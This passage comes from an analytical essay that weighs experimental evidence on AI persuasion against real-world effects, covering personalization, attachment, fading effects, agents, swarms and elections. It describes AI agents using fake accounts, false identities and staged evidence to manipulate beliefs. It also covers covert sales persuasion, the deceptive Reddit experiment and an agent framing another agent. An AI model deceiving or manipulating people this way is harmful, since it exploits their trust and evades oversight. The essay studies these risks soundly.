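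When GPT-4 had participants' personal data, the odds of a participant moving closer to its side were 81.2% higher than with human opponents who lacked the data (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Salvi and colleagues convert this to a 64.4% chance that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human, excluding ties. The same conversion gives an interval of 56% to 72%. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 steps on the five-point scale, or 9 points out of 100 (interval 3 to 15).

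These figures show that GPT-4 with personal data beat people who lacked it, but they do not show how much the data helped. Measuring that requires a comparison with GPT-4 debating without the data, which did not significantly outperform humans. The original article reported that the data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the benefit could be large or zero.

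The experiment was too small to settle the question. It had 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information. If shifts in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in earlier calculations, comparing two groups of that size will reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 points or more.

### Three methods in the British experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization on a much larger scale in 2025, using three methods:

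- They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations of which about half included that information plus nine more items, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose among candidate replies.

Personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any study. The gain is probably real, but on the measured trend, growth in training compute would add as much in less than five months.

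The two teams' results may not conflict. If 81.2% higher odds correspond to 9 points, then 48.7% higher odds correspond to roughly 6 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 12 that includes the other team's estimate of 0.43.

If the benefit really was larger in the American debates, the amount of data cannot be the reason, because the British models had more of it. A likelier reason is that the British models adapted to the participant even without personal data. They could respond to what the person wrote, and within a turn or two they might have picked up much of the information that the personalized models were given at the start. The American debates had only three stages, and in the first the two sides just set out their main arguments.

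Message length may also affect how much personalization helps. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose what to argue. They suspect that personal data improved this choice, since GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without it. A model that can write several paragraphs can make more arguments, and is more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the possible reasons that making more claims persuades better.

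The formula for the gain from choosing among replies, gain = *r* × *s* × *m*(*k*), can be used to estimate the benefit of having better data about a person. *r* is how well the persuader can predict which arguments will work on that person, and *s* is how much the arguments differ in their effect on them. If *s* is 3 points (an invented figure) and the persuader has *k* = 12 arguments to choose from, *m* is 1.63, and perfect knowledge of the person (*r* = 1) would add 4.9 points. With *r* at 0.1, a plausible value for a persuader who knows only a few demographic facts, the gain is 0.5 points. Months of private conversations might raise *r* a good deal, but if people differ little in what persuades them, *s* will be small and even perfect knowledge will add little.

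Personalization can also make a message less persuasive when it relies on a wrong guess about the reader. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person worked less well than generic ones. A persuader that infers somebody's politics from a few posts will sometimes guess wrong, and those errors offset part of the gain from its correct guesses.

A friendlier manner does not seem to be an easy substitute for better arguments. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes versions of an assistant that were warm, tailored their answers to the user's context, or did both. Either feature alone made the assistant less persuasive. With both, it was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain version, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither feature made people trust it more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that emotional language in chats about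 charity changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

### Trust in a familiar assistant

Neither Salvi's team nor Hackenburg's tested the effect of knowledge and trust built up over months of use. Someone who asks the same assistant about work, health and family gives it far more information than a survey would collect. They may also come to rely on it, as the politician does in *Powerful misaligned AIs*, or grow attached to it, like the users of Barnes's imagined companion. But *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which tested a single shopping session, warns that repeated use could either strengthen the effect or make people sceptical.

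*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how trust changes over five conversations with the same AI adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the adviser and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it.

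When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed an adviser with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the good adviser 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start. Their trust in the good adviser did not grow, and they became more cautious only when they saw the AI make mistakes.

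Evidence about trust in AI advisers both weakens and supports the forecasts. If people already trust an unfamiliar AI, a standard experiment captures much of the effect of trust, and long familiarity adds less. But a good record helps an adviser keep that trust, and Jones and colleagues found that it helped AI advisers more than human ones. On political questions, where nobody supplies the correct answer, an assistant could keep people's trust whether or not it deserved it. Results from five short conversations in one session are still weak evidence about the effects of a year of daily use.

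### Memory and attachment

The closest experiment to that kind of daily use is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make it anything from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomly assigned whether the model could see the person's earlier chats and whether the conversations were about personal matters or British policy.

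In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. People still grew more attached, feeling sadder each week about the conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm models. Giving the model access to earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, which suggests that memory alone may not make an assistant more influential.

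The measure closest to persuasion was reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Warm models raised reliance by only 2.7 points. Discussing personal matters rather than policy raised it by 8.6 points, and this difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. If reliance makes people easier to persuade, an assistant that helps someone through a divorce may gain more influence than one that debates politics with them every day. Kirk and colleagues also found that people's beliefs about AI consciousness had shifted after four weeks. The warm models claimed to have emotions and experiences, and those claims may themselves have been persuasive.

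Other research suggests that attachment can form quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had AI companions spent a month talking to a generic chatbot, and from the third week their feelings about it grew more like their feelings about their own companions. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, summarized in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it.

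None of these results shows that an attached user is easier to persuade. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to use one assistant for several months, then have either that assistant or an unfamiliar one argue for a new policy. Giving only some of the assistants access to the old chats would separate the effect of memory from the effect of attachment.

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, they rated how far the conversation had changed their views. These ratings can show whether self-reported change rises or falls with repeated contact, but there was no control group to show what would have happened without the AI. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations, and they may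 have been unusually willing to argue with an AI.

### How long one conversation lasts

Repeated conversations can build up an effect only if some of it lasts from one to the next. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the contests with experts in September 2026, they measured how much of both the AI's and the human persuaders' effects remained. The table compares the effects of the same conversations initially and at follow-up.

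| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards, in points | Effect 5 to 10 months later, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the humans, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. It kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, although the researchers had thought its effect might fade faster because its long, rapid messages left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. Detecting an effect after so long also makes it less likely that participants had simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

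The effect on donations did not last in the same way. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers gave participants another £1 to keep or donate, and could no longer detect any effect of having talked to the AI or to a canvasser. They had not preregistered either follow-up, though they used the same statistical models as in their original analyses.

Effects on hostility between political parties also seem to fade quickly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Democrats' added warmth towards Republicans had mostly faded after a week, and what remained was concentrated among the more extreme partisans. Most effects in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also disappeared, but talking to an AI that played a political opponent who agreed with the participant had a lasting effect on how far apart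 people thought the two sides were on the issues.

Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect shrank to 39% of its size every month, AI's 12.9-point effect would have fallen to 0.1 points after five months. The measured effect was 1.9 points, so part of it may last much longer than the rest, though the two follow-ups are not strictly comparable.

### When repeated conversations add up

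The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that each conversation moves a person by *E* points and that a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. Just after conversation number *n*, the total is

*E* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*),

which levels off at *E* / (1 − *r*). The table sets *E* at 10 points and assumes that 40% of an effect remains after a month, which is about the same as losing a fifth of it each week. In the third row, each conversation is only half as powerful as the one before, because the AI runs out of new arguments. In the last row, 1.5 of each conversation's 10 points never fade, and 30% of the rest survives each month.

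| Assumptions | Total after 2 conversations | After 4 | After 12 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly; everything fades | 14 | 16 | 17 | Levels off at 17 |
| Weekly; everything fades | 18 | 30 | 47 | Levels off at 50 |
| Weekly; everything fades and each conversation is half as powerful as the last | 13 | 12 | 2 | Returns to 0 |
| Monthly; a small part never fades | 14 | 18 | 30 | Keeps rising until the scale runs out |

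Fading keeps the total effect of monthly conversations low unless part of each effect is permanent. When conversations are weekly, fading matters much less than whether the AI still has something new to say. Twelve weekly conversations leave people 47 points from where they started if each is as powerful as the first, but 2 points if each is half as powerful as the one before. No published experiment shows which is closer. The 2-point figure may be too low for an assistant that can bring in the week's news, and the 47-point figure is certainly too high for anyone who starts near the top of the scale.

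Repetition would also make the trend steeper. On the dialogue trend, ten times the compute adds 1.59 points to the effect of a single conversation. Under the assumptions of the second row, it would add five times as much, or about 8 points, to the level that people eventually reach. The formula also applies to human persuaders, so the multiplier is the same for a friend who talks to someone every week. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make text messages unusually effective.

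## Whether AI agents could break the trend

The measured trends all come from experiments in which researchers recruited and paid people to read one message or have one conversation. The model could only write and did not have to find an audience. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps through accounts, tools and other software, would have to find its own audience. But it could also choose whom to approach and when, test messages against each other, use many accounts, or arrange events so that people reach the intended conclusion without being given an argument.

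A rough equation separates what the experiments measured from what an agent could change:

total influence = *N* × *p* × *E* × *s*

Here *N* is the number of people the persuader approaches, *p* is the share who engage, *E* is the effect of the conversation on those who do, and *s* is the share of that effect left when they vote, buy or decide. In the standard experiment, researchers set *N*, pay participants, which keeps *p* close to 1, and survey them within minutes, which keeps *s* at 1. The trends describe only how *E* grows with model size.

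### Whom to approach, and when

Campaigns already use AI to text with voters, but people still make most of the choices an agent would take over. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot made with the company Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. The chatbot favored Chris Taylor, who won, but her win alone doesn't show whether the chatbot helped.

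A persuader can raise *E* by choosing whom to approach, even if its writing doesn't improve. Going by the British experiments, one that approached only people who disagreed would do about 60% better than average, provided those people were as willing to talk as everyone else.

Good timing raises *s* because most of the effect fades within months. A conversation the weekend before a vote could count for several times as much as the same one in spring. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, anyone who has received a text from Convos can reply with a question at any time until the campaign ends, so the timing is partly up to the voter. Human campaigns also choose whom to contact and when, but an agent could make those choices separately for each person.

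The most room for improvement is in *p*. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Vector Political, which sells AI texting to campaigns, had sent 2.5 million messages that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Even if each conversation moved opinion by 12.9 points, as in the contests with paid participants, the average effect would be 0.13 points per text. An agent that got two conversations from every 100 texts would double that average, whereas growth in compute would take about 12 years to double *E* on the dialogue trend.

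These are the company's own figures, and they are little help in judging how well an agent would find an audience. A Republican strategist told Javaid that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when somebody replies.

The channel also matters, because short messages lose much of what let AI beat the debaters. Convos tells campaigns and their bots to send a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, because its chief executive thinks the era of long political texts is over. A texting bot that replies within 30 seconds still keeps some of its speed. An agent could start a conversation by text and then move it somewhere better suited to long messages, but people would probably drop out along the way.

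### Testing messages and keeping what works

In most experiments, the persuaders could not use the results from one participant to change their approach to the next. An agent could send two versions of a message, drop the worse one and try again. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents with enough feedback could run millions of small tests and spread the winning versions far faster than people could.

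How fast an agent learns would depend on what it can observe. Replies are easy to count, but they are rare. An agent would need to send each of two opening messages to about 163,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the reply rate from 1% to 1.1%. Vector Political's 2.5 million texts would be enough for seven such tests. Learning which of two arguments changes minds by 1 point more would take about 12,500 conversations, so the company could have made about two such comparisons, and only if the voters had also answered a survey. A single campaign would therefore fall far short of millions of useful tests, unless the differences between messages were much larger. A company with a popular chatbot would have enough conversations, but it would still need to know which ones had changed people's minds.

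An agent that learned from replies would probably get better at starting conversations before it got better at persuading people. Likes and views are more plentiful than replies but are even weaker evidence of persuasion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform, built with Claude models, that targeted voters in Malaysia. Its dashboards tracked the likes and views that its own fake accounts generated, and users could set how many artificial views each target should receive. An agent that used those numbers as its measure of success would learn to inflate them.

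Some operators of fake accounts have planned tests on real audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centers for high electricity bills. One of the group's work reports proposed repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook. But the campaign attracted little genuine engagement, which would have left the group with little feedback to learn from.

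### Many accounts and the appearance of agreement

Participants in the experiments met one persuader at a time. One AI agent or several working together could make it look as if many unconnected people had reached the same view. Schroeder and colleagues use the term "malicious AI swarm" for a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work toward shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

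Apparent agreement is persuasive because independent opinions are evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and each stranger's endorsement multiplies the reader's odds by 1.5 (an invented figure). Ten independent endorsements would raise the odds to about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰), leaving the reader 98% sure. If one operator posted all ten from different accounts, together they deserve no more weight than a single endorsement, which would leave the reader 60% sure. The accounts could therefore have a large effect without making a good argument, as long as the reader believes they are independent.

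Real operations have a much weaker record. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's human-run Twitter campaign of 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content. They think AI could overcome the costs and slow pace that limited such campaigns. But faster posting would not necessarily reach many more users, because the same 1% might see most of the extra posts too.

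Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used Claude. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles drew little visible response. A Malaysian platform had about a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic rated both operations Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on a single platform) to six. An operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four, but it broadcast through an FM radio station. State media outlets that already had audiences achieved the widest genuine reach.

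These cases may make AI swarms look weaker than they are. Anthropic stopped some of the operations before they could build an audience, and the most successful operators may not have been caught. People ran most of the operations themselves and used Claude as a writer or programmer, so these cases are poor evidence about agents working largely alone. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, calls swarms a "plausible near-future escalation" and says that their full capabilities are still emerging.

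Persuaders can also use a false identity to exploit people's trust in a real person. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators cloned an activist's account and used it to talk to his contacts inside Iran. This avoids another limit of the experiments, in which the persuader was always a stranger. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in a test had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

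### Changing the situation instead of arguing

People can discount an argument because of who is making it, but they are less suspicious of what they see for themselves. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could produce beliefs in simulated characters by controlling what the characters saw. For example, a model can make a hotel guest wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard by putting it there while the guest watches, sending the guest out of the room and then moving the clock. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other characters' beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

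GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. Older models failed almost completely. Of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, Claude 3 Haiku completed one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 209 and GPT-5 completed 350. This improvement is far steeper than any that has been measured for persuasion in conversation.

The scoring exaggerates the jump, because a model had to get every part of a task right. A model that gets each part right 70% of the time will complete a six-part task 12% of the time, while one that gets each part right 95% of the time will complete it 74% of the time. Even so, planning could matter more for agents than it has for chatbots, since Moore and colleagues found that o3 could persuade people in conversation without showing that it could plan around what those people knew.

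The simulated characters went wherever the model sent them and had no aims of their own. Real people are harder to direct, and Slater and colleagues think current systems probably cannot yet pursue such plans coherently over enough steps. In a more realistic version, the agent would only need to control information. In one of their examples, an agent that has done something wrong makes it easy to find documents that implicate another agent and suppresses the rest. The political adviser in *Powerful misaligned AIs* gains influence in much the same way.

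### Why more contacts may add little

Agents face obstacles that the experiments removed. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that many platforms and messaging systems require people to prove who they are, and they expect these checks to become stricter as AI improves. Platforms also remove fake accounts, and X appears to have suspended a group linked to one of the Chinese operations without OpenAI's help. The French network drew attention to itself by publishing almost identical articles on different sites within three minutes.

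Agents could avoid that mistake. Detection often relies on accounts behaving too much alike, and a swarm can vary its wording and timing. Schroeder and colleagues add that platforms may be reluctant to act because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They propose continuous monitoring with public audits, and penalties such as removing noncompliant platforms from app stores. They expect these defenses to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover, but not to stop every swarm.

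Even better-disguised agents would have to compete with rival persuaders. If both sides in an election use agents, their effects may largely cancel out. The two sides also compete for the same attention, so *p* tends to fall as *N* rises. If every campaign doubles its texts and people become half as likely to reply, the number of conversations stays the same. One voter told Javaid that she sometimes got five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed" by them. The head of a group that helps Democratic campaigns said that texting had worked until campaigns overused it.

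Tiny effects also don't necessarily add up. A thousand posts that each move a reader by a hundredth of a point will move someone 10 points only if that person reads all of them and the last has as much effect as the first, and most people would ignore nearly all of them.

### Influence in total and influence per person

An agent could greatly increase total influence without being any more persuasive to the people it reaches. Finding more people raises *N*, better openings raise *p*, and better timing raises *s*, but none of these changes the slope of *E*. Choosing easier targets raises the average *E*, but a human persuader with the same targets would gain too.

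Apparent consensus and staged evidence could move the same person further than an argument would. Measuring their effect per contact would be misleading, because someone might see 40 posts from six accounts and change their mind even though each post has a negligible effect. Studies should therefore measure the effect per person over the whole campaign.

Altman's 2023 forecast and Burtell and Woodside's warning were about persuasive skill. Barnes also meant the effect on each user, though she allowed months for it to develop. Altman's later worry about accidental persuasion was about total influence, and Kokotajlo was concerned with both skill and total influence. A texting agent that reached every voter could fulfill the forecasts about total influence even if it was less persuasive in conversation than a good canvasser.

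### How to test an agent fairly

A fair test would give an agent and a team of human professionals the same goal, budget, time, information about their targets, and rules on honesty and the number of accounts. Researchers would randomly assign people to the agent, the human team, or a control group that neither could contact. They would then survey everyone, including people who had ignored every message, because counting only those who replied would hide how hard the rest were to reach.

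Such an experiment on ordinary voters would need about 370,000 people in each group to reliably detect an average effect of 0.13 points, as in the texting example, if individual shifts again had a standard deviation of 20. Covertly persuading people who had not agreed to take part would also be unethical.

In a more practical version, researchers would recruit volunteers to use a private social network for a month and tell them that some accounts might be AI. Volunteers would influence each other, so researchers would assign whole communities, rather than individuals, to the agent, the human team or neither. The average difference between communities would measure influence per person targeted. Researchers could then remove abilities such as choosing targets or running extra accounts, one at a time, to see which mattered. They would also need to repeat the test with small and large models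 using the same tools, to see whether agency adds the same amount of persuasion at every model size or adds more for larger models, making the trend steeper.

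## The case that success in experiments does not become influence in the world

In the autumn of 2026, several writers argued that AI's success at persuading people in experiments is a poor guide to its influence elsewhere. They accept that AI can persuade people who talk to it, but doubt that it can get many people to do so outside a study. People in an experiment have already agreed to talk, whereas Vector Political got about one conversation from every 100 texts it sent to voters.

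### Attention and its price

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view the person already holds. He illustrates the 10-point average effect in the British experiments with a bar customer who is mildly opposed to beer. After a chat with the barman, the customer feels lukewarm about beer and still prefers white wine. Simon expects the same obstacles to limit helpful uses of AI persuasion, such as encouraging people to quit smoking.

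Getting people's attention also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps, in which a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. It compares chatbots with ordinary campaign methods, using two survey experiments and a simulated campaign. According to Simon, the paper estimates that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million would persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI instead of 10,000.

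That is a useful saving, but a modest one for a technology that makes conversation almost free. A simple equation shows why:

cost per persuaded voter = (cost of reaching a listener + cost of the conversation) / share of listeners persuaded.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $8 to find someone willing to listen and $2 to pay a human to talk to them, and that one listener in ten changes sides. Each persuaded voter then costs $100. If an AI held the conversations for free, that would fall only to $80, because most of the money is spent finding listeners.

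A more persuasive model would help more, since it raises the share of people who change sides. But if that share grows in proportion to the persuasive effect, the dialogue trend of 1.1 points a year would cut the cost by only about 8% a year. The estimate of $48 to $75 predates the models that beat the experts, so the current cost may be lower.

Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that someone persuaded by a chatbot will probably also meet opposing persuasion, especially during an election, and that whatever led them to their old view is still there when the chat ends. Part of his reassurance is out of date, because he was writing about models that had not clearly beaten a static message. His point about old views returning has held up better, since most of AI's effect in the 2026 contests disappeared within months.

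### A lower estimate of AI's ability

Linch notes that experiments suggest AI persuades at least as well as professionals, but that AI persuasion in the real world seems much rarer and less effective than those results would suggest, with some notable exceptions. Linch gives more weight to the real-world impression, with moderate uncertainty, and therefore ranks current AI below the median professional.

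Linch's view differs from the contest results partly because Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include holding attention and building relationships. AI could be poor at both even if it won every typed argument. Linch also thinks Hackenburg and colleagues overstated their fundraising result, because the donations were so small.

The weakness of Linch's estimate is that it rests on an overall impression of the world, which nobody else can check. If an AI helped write a successful speech or sales pitch, there would probably be no sign of it. Failures are easier to spot because people can tell that clumsy bots are bots.

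### Looking for effects in an election

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, tries to replace that impression with evidence. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, people should be able to see it working. He considers only the kind of persuasion the experiments measure, in which AI presents information and opinions directly, and excludes cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

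His main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who did about 90% of the spending, lost badly. Campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements had not been very effective. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

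This is weak evidence about chatbots, because voters cannot argue with an advertisement, whether a person or an AI made it. It also does not show that the advertisements failed. At $100 per persuaded voter, the Republican share of the money would have won over about 1.7 million people and the Democratic share about 0.2 million. The difference of 1.5 million is roughly 1.5% of an electorate of a little over 100 million, and a four-point polling error could easily hide it. If the advertisements ran for weeks, the polls would also have picked up much of their effect already.

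Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more informative. One campaign that texted voters using chatbots reported that 1.7% of the people it targeted responded, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 who responded and 170 to 340 who stayed for an hour or more. If everyone who responded had moved by 12.9 points, as participants did in the contests, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been 0.22 points.

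The low response rate supports Simon's argument about attention, but it does not show that the chatbot failed to persuade the people who answered. A few of them spent far more time with it than participants in the contests typically spent with the AI.

Tadepalli also points to foreign propaganda. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project, a watchdog, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He may well be right, but accounts without followers would fail even if a skilled human wrote their posts.

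He thinks the experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants volunteer their attention, whereas a canvasser has to stop people from shutting the door. Participants also treat the AI as a trustworthy source and probably do not hold their views very strongly, since they agreed to discuss them.

The point about weak views is the most doubtful of these. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% for at least two months. People who believe in conspiracy theories are usually thought hard to persuade. But the experiment had no human persuaders, so it cannot show whether a skilled person would have done as well.

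AI has improved fastest at tasks with answers that software can check, and Tadepalli uses the gap between experiments and elections to consider whether that progress extends to "fuzzy" tasks such as AI research. Persuasion is one of the few fuzzy tasks for which people can compare test results with real-world events. But the comparison is informative about other fuzzy tasks only if AI fails because it is bad at persuading people. If it fails because people do not answer its texts, the midterms provide little evidence about its ability to do research, which does not depend on getting strangers' attention.

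### Persuading people against their own interest

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the narrower prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This was part of a larger argument that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, because invention, application-building and adoption happen at different speeds. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, cites them as already suggesting in 2023 that such models might have little impact in this area.

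The contests with experts are not evidence against this forecast, because a participant who comes to favour a higher pension age has given nothing up, and someone who donates part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children presumably wants to help children.

The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues come a little closer to measuring actions that require effort or sacrifice. An AI's effect on people's opinions did not predict its effect on whether they signed, so success at changing opinions is poor evidence that an AI will be good at changing behaviour. But all eight strategies in the second study got more people to sign, so sceptics cannot claim that AI changes only what people tell researchers.

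A test of the forecast would need to ask people to give up something they care about, and compare AI with trained human persuaders attempting the same task. Fraud is the obvious example, but no ethics committee would allow a realistic version. Experiments with shoppers are a milder substitute.

### Shopping with an assistant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,012 people who often read e-books. Each chose one book to receive from a real catalogue of Kindle titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five frontier models. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored in their own records, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

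After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books they thought the software had favoured. The last column below gives the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no promotion as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that placed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
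| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Position in the list barely mattered, while active persuasion nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book. The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on that share. Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective, but it still worked much better than a search engine, and few people noticed it.

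The stakes were very low, though. Only about a third of participants kept their book when they could swap it for $1, and in a pilot almost everyone swapped it for $2. Steering people between books they would give up for $2 is very different from talking them into a bad mortgage. The chatbots also did not make people more likely to keep their books, so they changed which book people picked without making them value it more. When participants learned which books the chatbot had been promoting, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points.

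No human salesperson took part, so the experiments cannot show that AI sells better than a person. They matter because shoppers start the conversation with an assistant to get advice, whereas a campaign has to interrupt people. In surveys the paper cites, 30% to 45% of American consumers used generative AI to research or compare products, and about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Simon's argument about attention applies much less to a company whose customers are already talking to its AI.

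### Voters and Reddit users

In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion before real national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points. According to Tadepalli, the conversations shifted preferences by several times as much as typical political advertisements do. Simon notes that, as in the British experiments, the AI persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence.

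The setting was realistic, but participants entered the conversation in an unrealistic way, having knowingly agreed to talk to an AI. They also reported a preference rather than casting a vote. If a campaign got the same 3.9-point effect among the 1.7% of voters who answer its texts, the average effect across everyone it targeted would be 0.07 points.

University of Zurich researchers ran a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView that was closer to ordinary life. The Reddit users were unpaid and did not know that they were in a study or that GPT-4o was writing to them. The AI ranked at the 98th percentile of real users. This is the best evidence that AI persuasion can work outside a survey, but the evidence has serious problems.

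First, the ranking does not isolate skill at argument, because the AI had two advantages that an ordinary user arguing honestly lacked. For some replies, another model guessed the poster's personal traits, such as age and politics, from their Reddit history. The AI also posed as invented people, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The users had not consented, and some of them took advice or sympathy from invented people. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash, so it never went through peer review and the 98th percentile figure remains unverified. The controversy also gave them strong reason to stop discussing it.

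Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks the lies make it more realistic, because anyone using AI to cause serious harm will probably lie too. That is a good reason to take the experiment seriously as a warning about fraud or manipulation. The experiment is weaker evidence for Altman's forecast, since a human willing to invent a different life story for every reader might also have ranked highly.

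Even in the Reddit experiment, the AI did not have to win anyone's attention, because people post on r/ChangeMyView to get replies. The experiment is evidence that AI can persuade people who are not paid to participate, but it does not weaken Simon's argument.

### Why a capable persuader might leave few traces

People who think AI is already a powerful persuader can explain the missing effects in several ways, one of which is that organisations adopt new technology slowly. Campaigns rely on familiar routines, and few had used chatbots to talk to voters before 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory predicts such a delay.

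But Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out an exception to this theory in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, which is that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Propagandists have been using ChatGPT since at least 2024, with poor results. Slow adoption can explain why a cautious political party has not tried AI persuasion, but it cannot explain why propagandists who did try it had so little success that they had to reply to their own posts.

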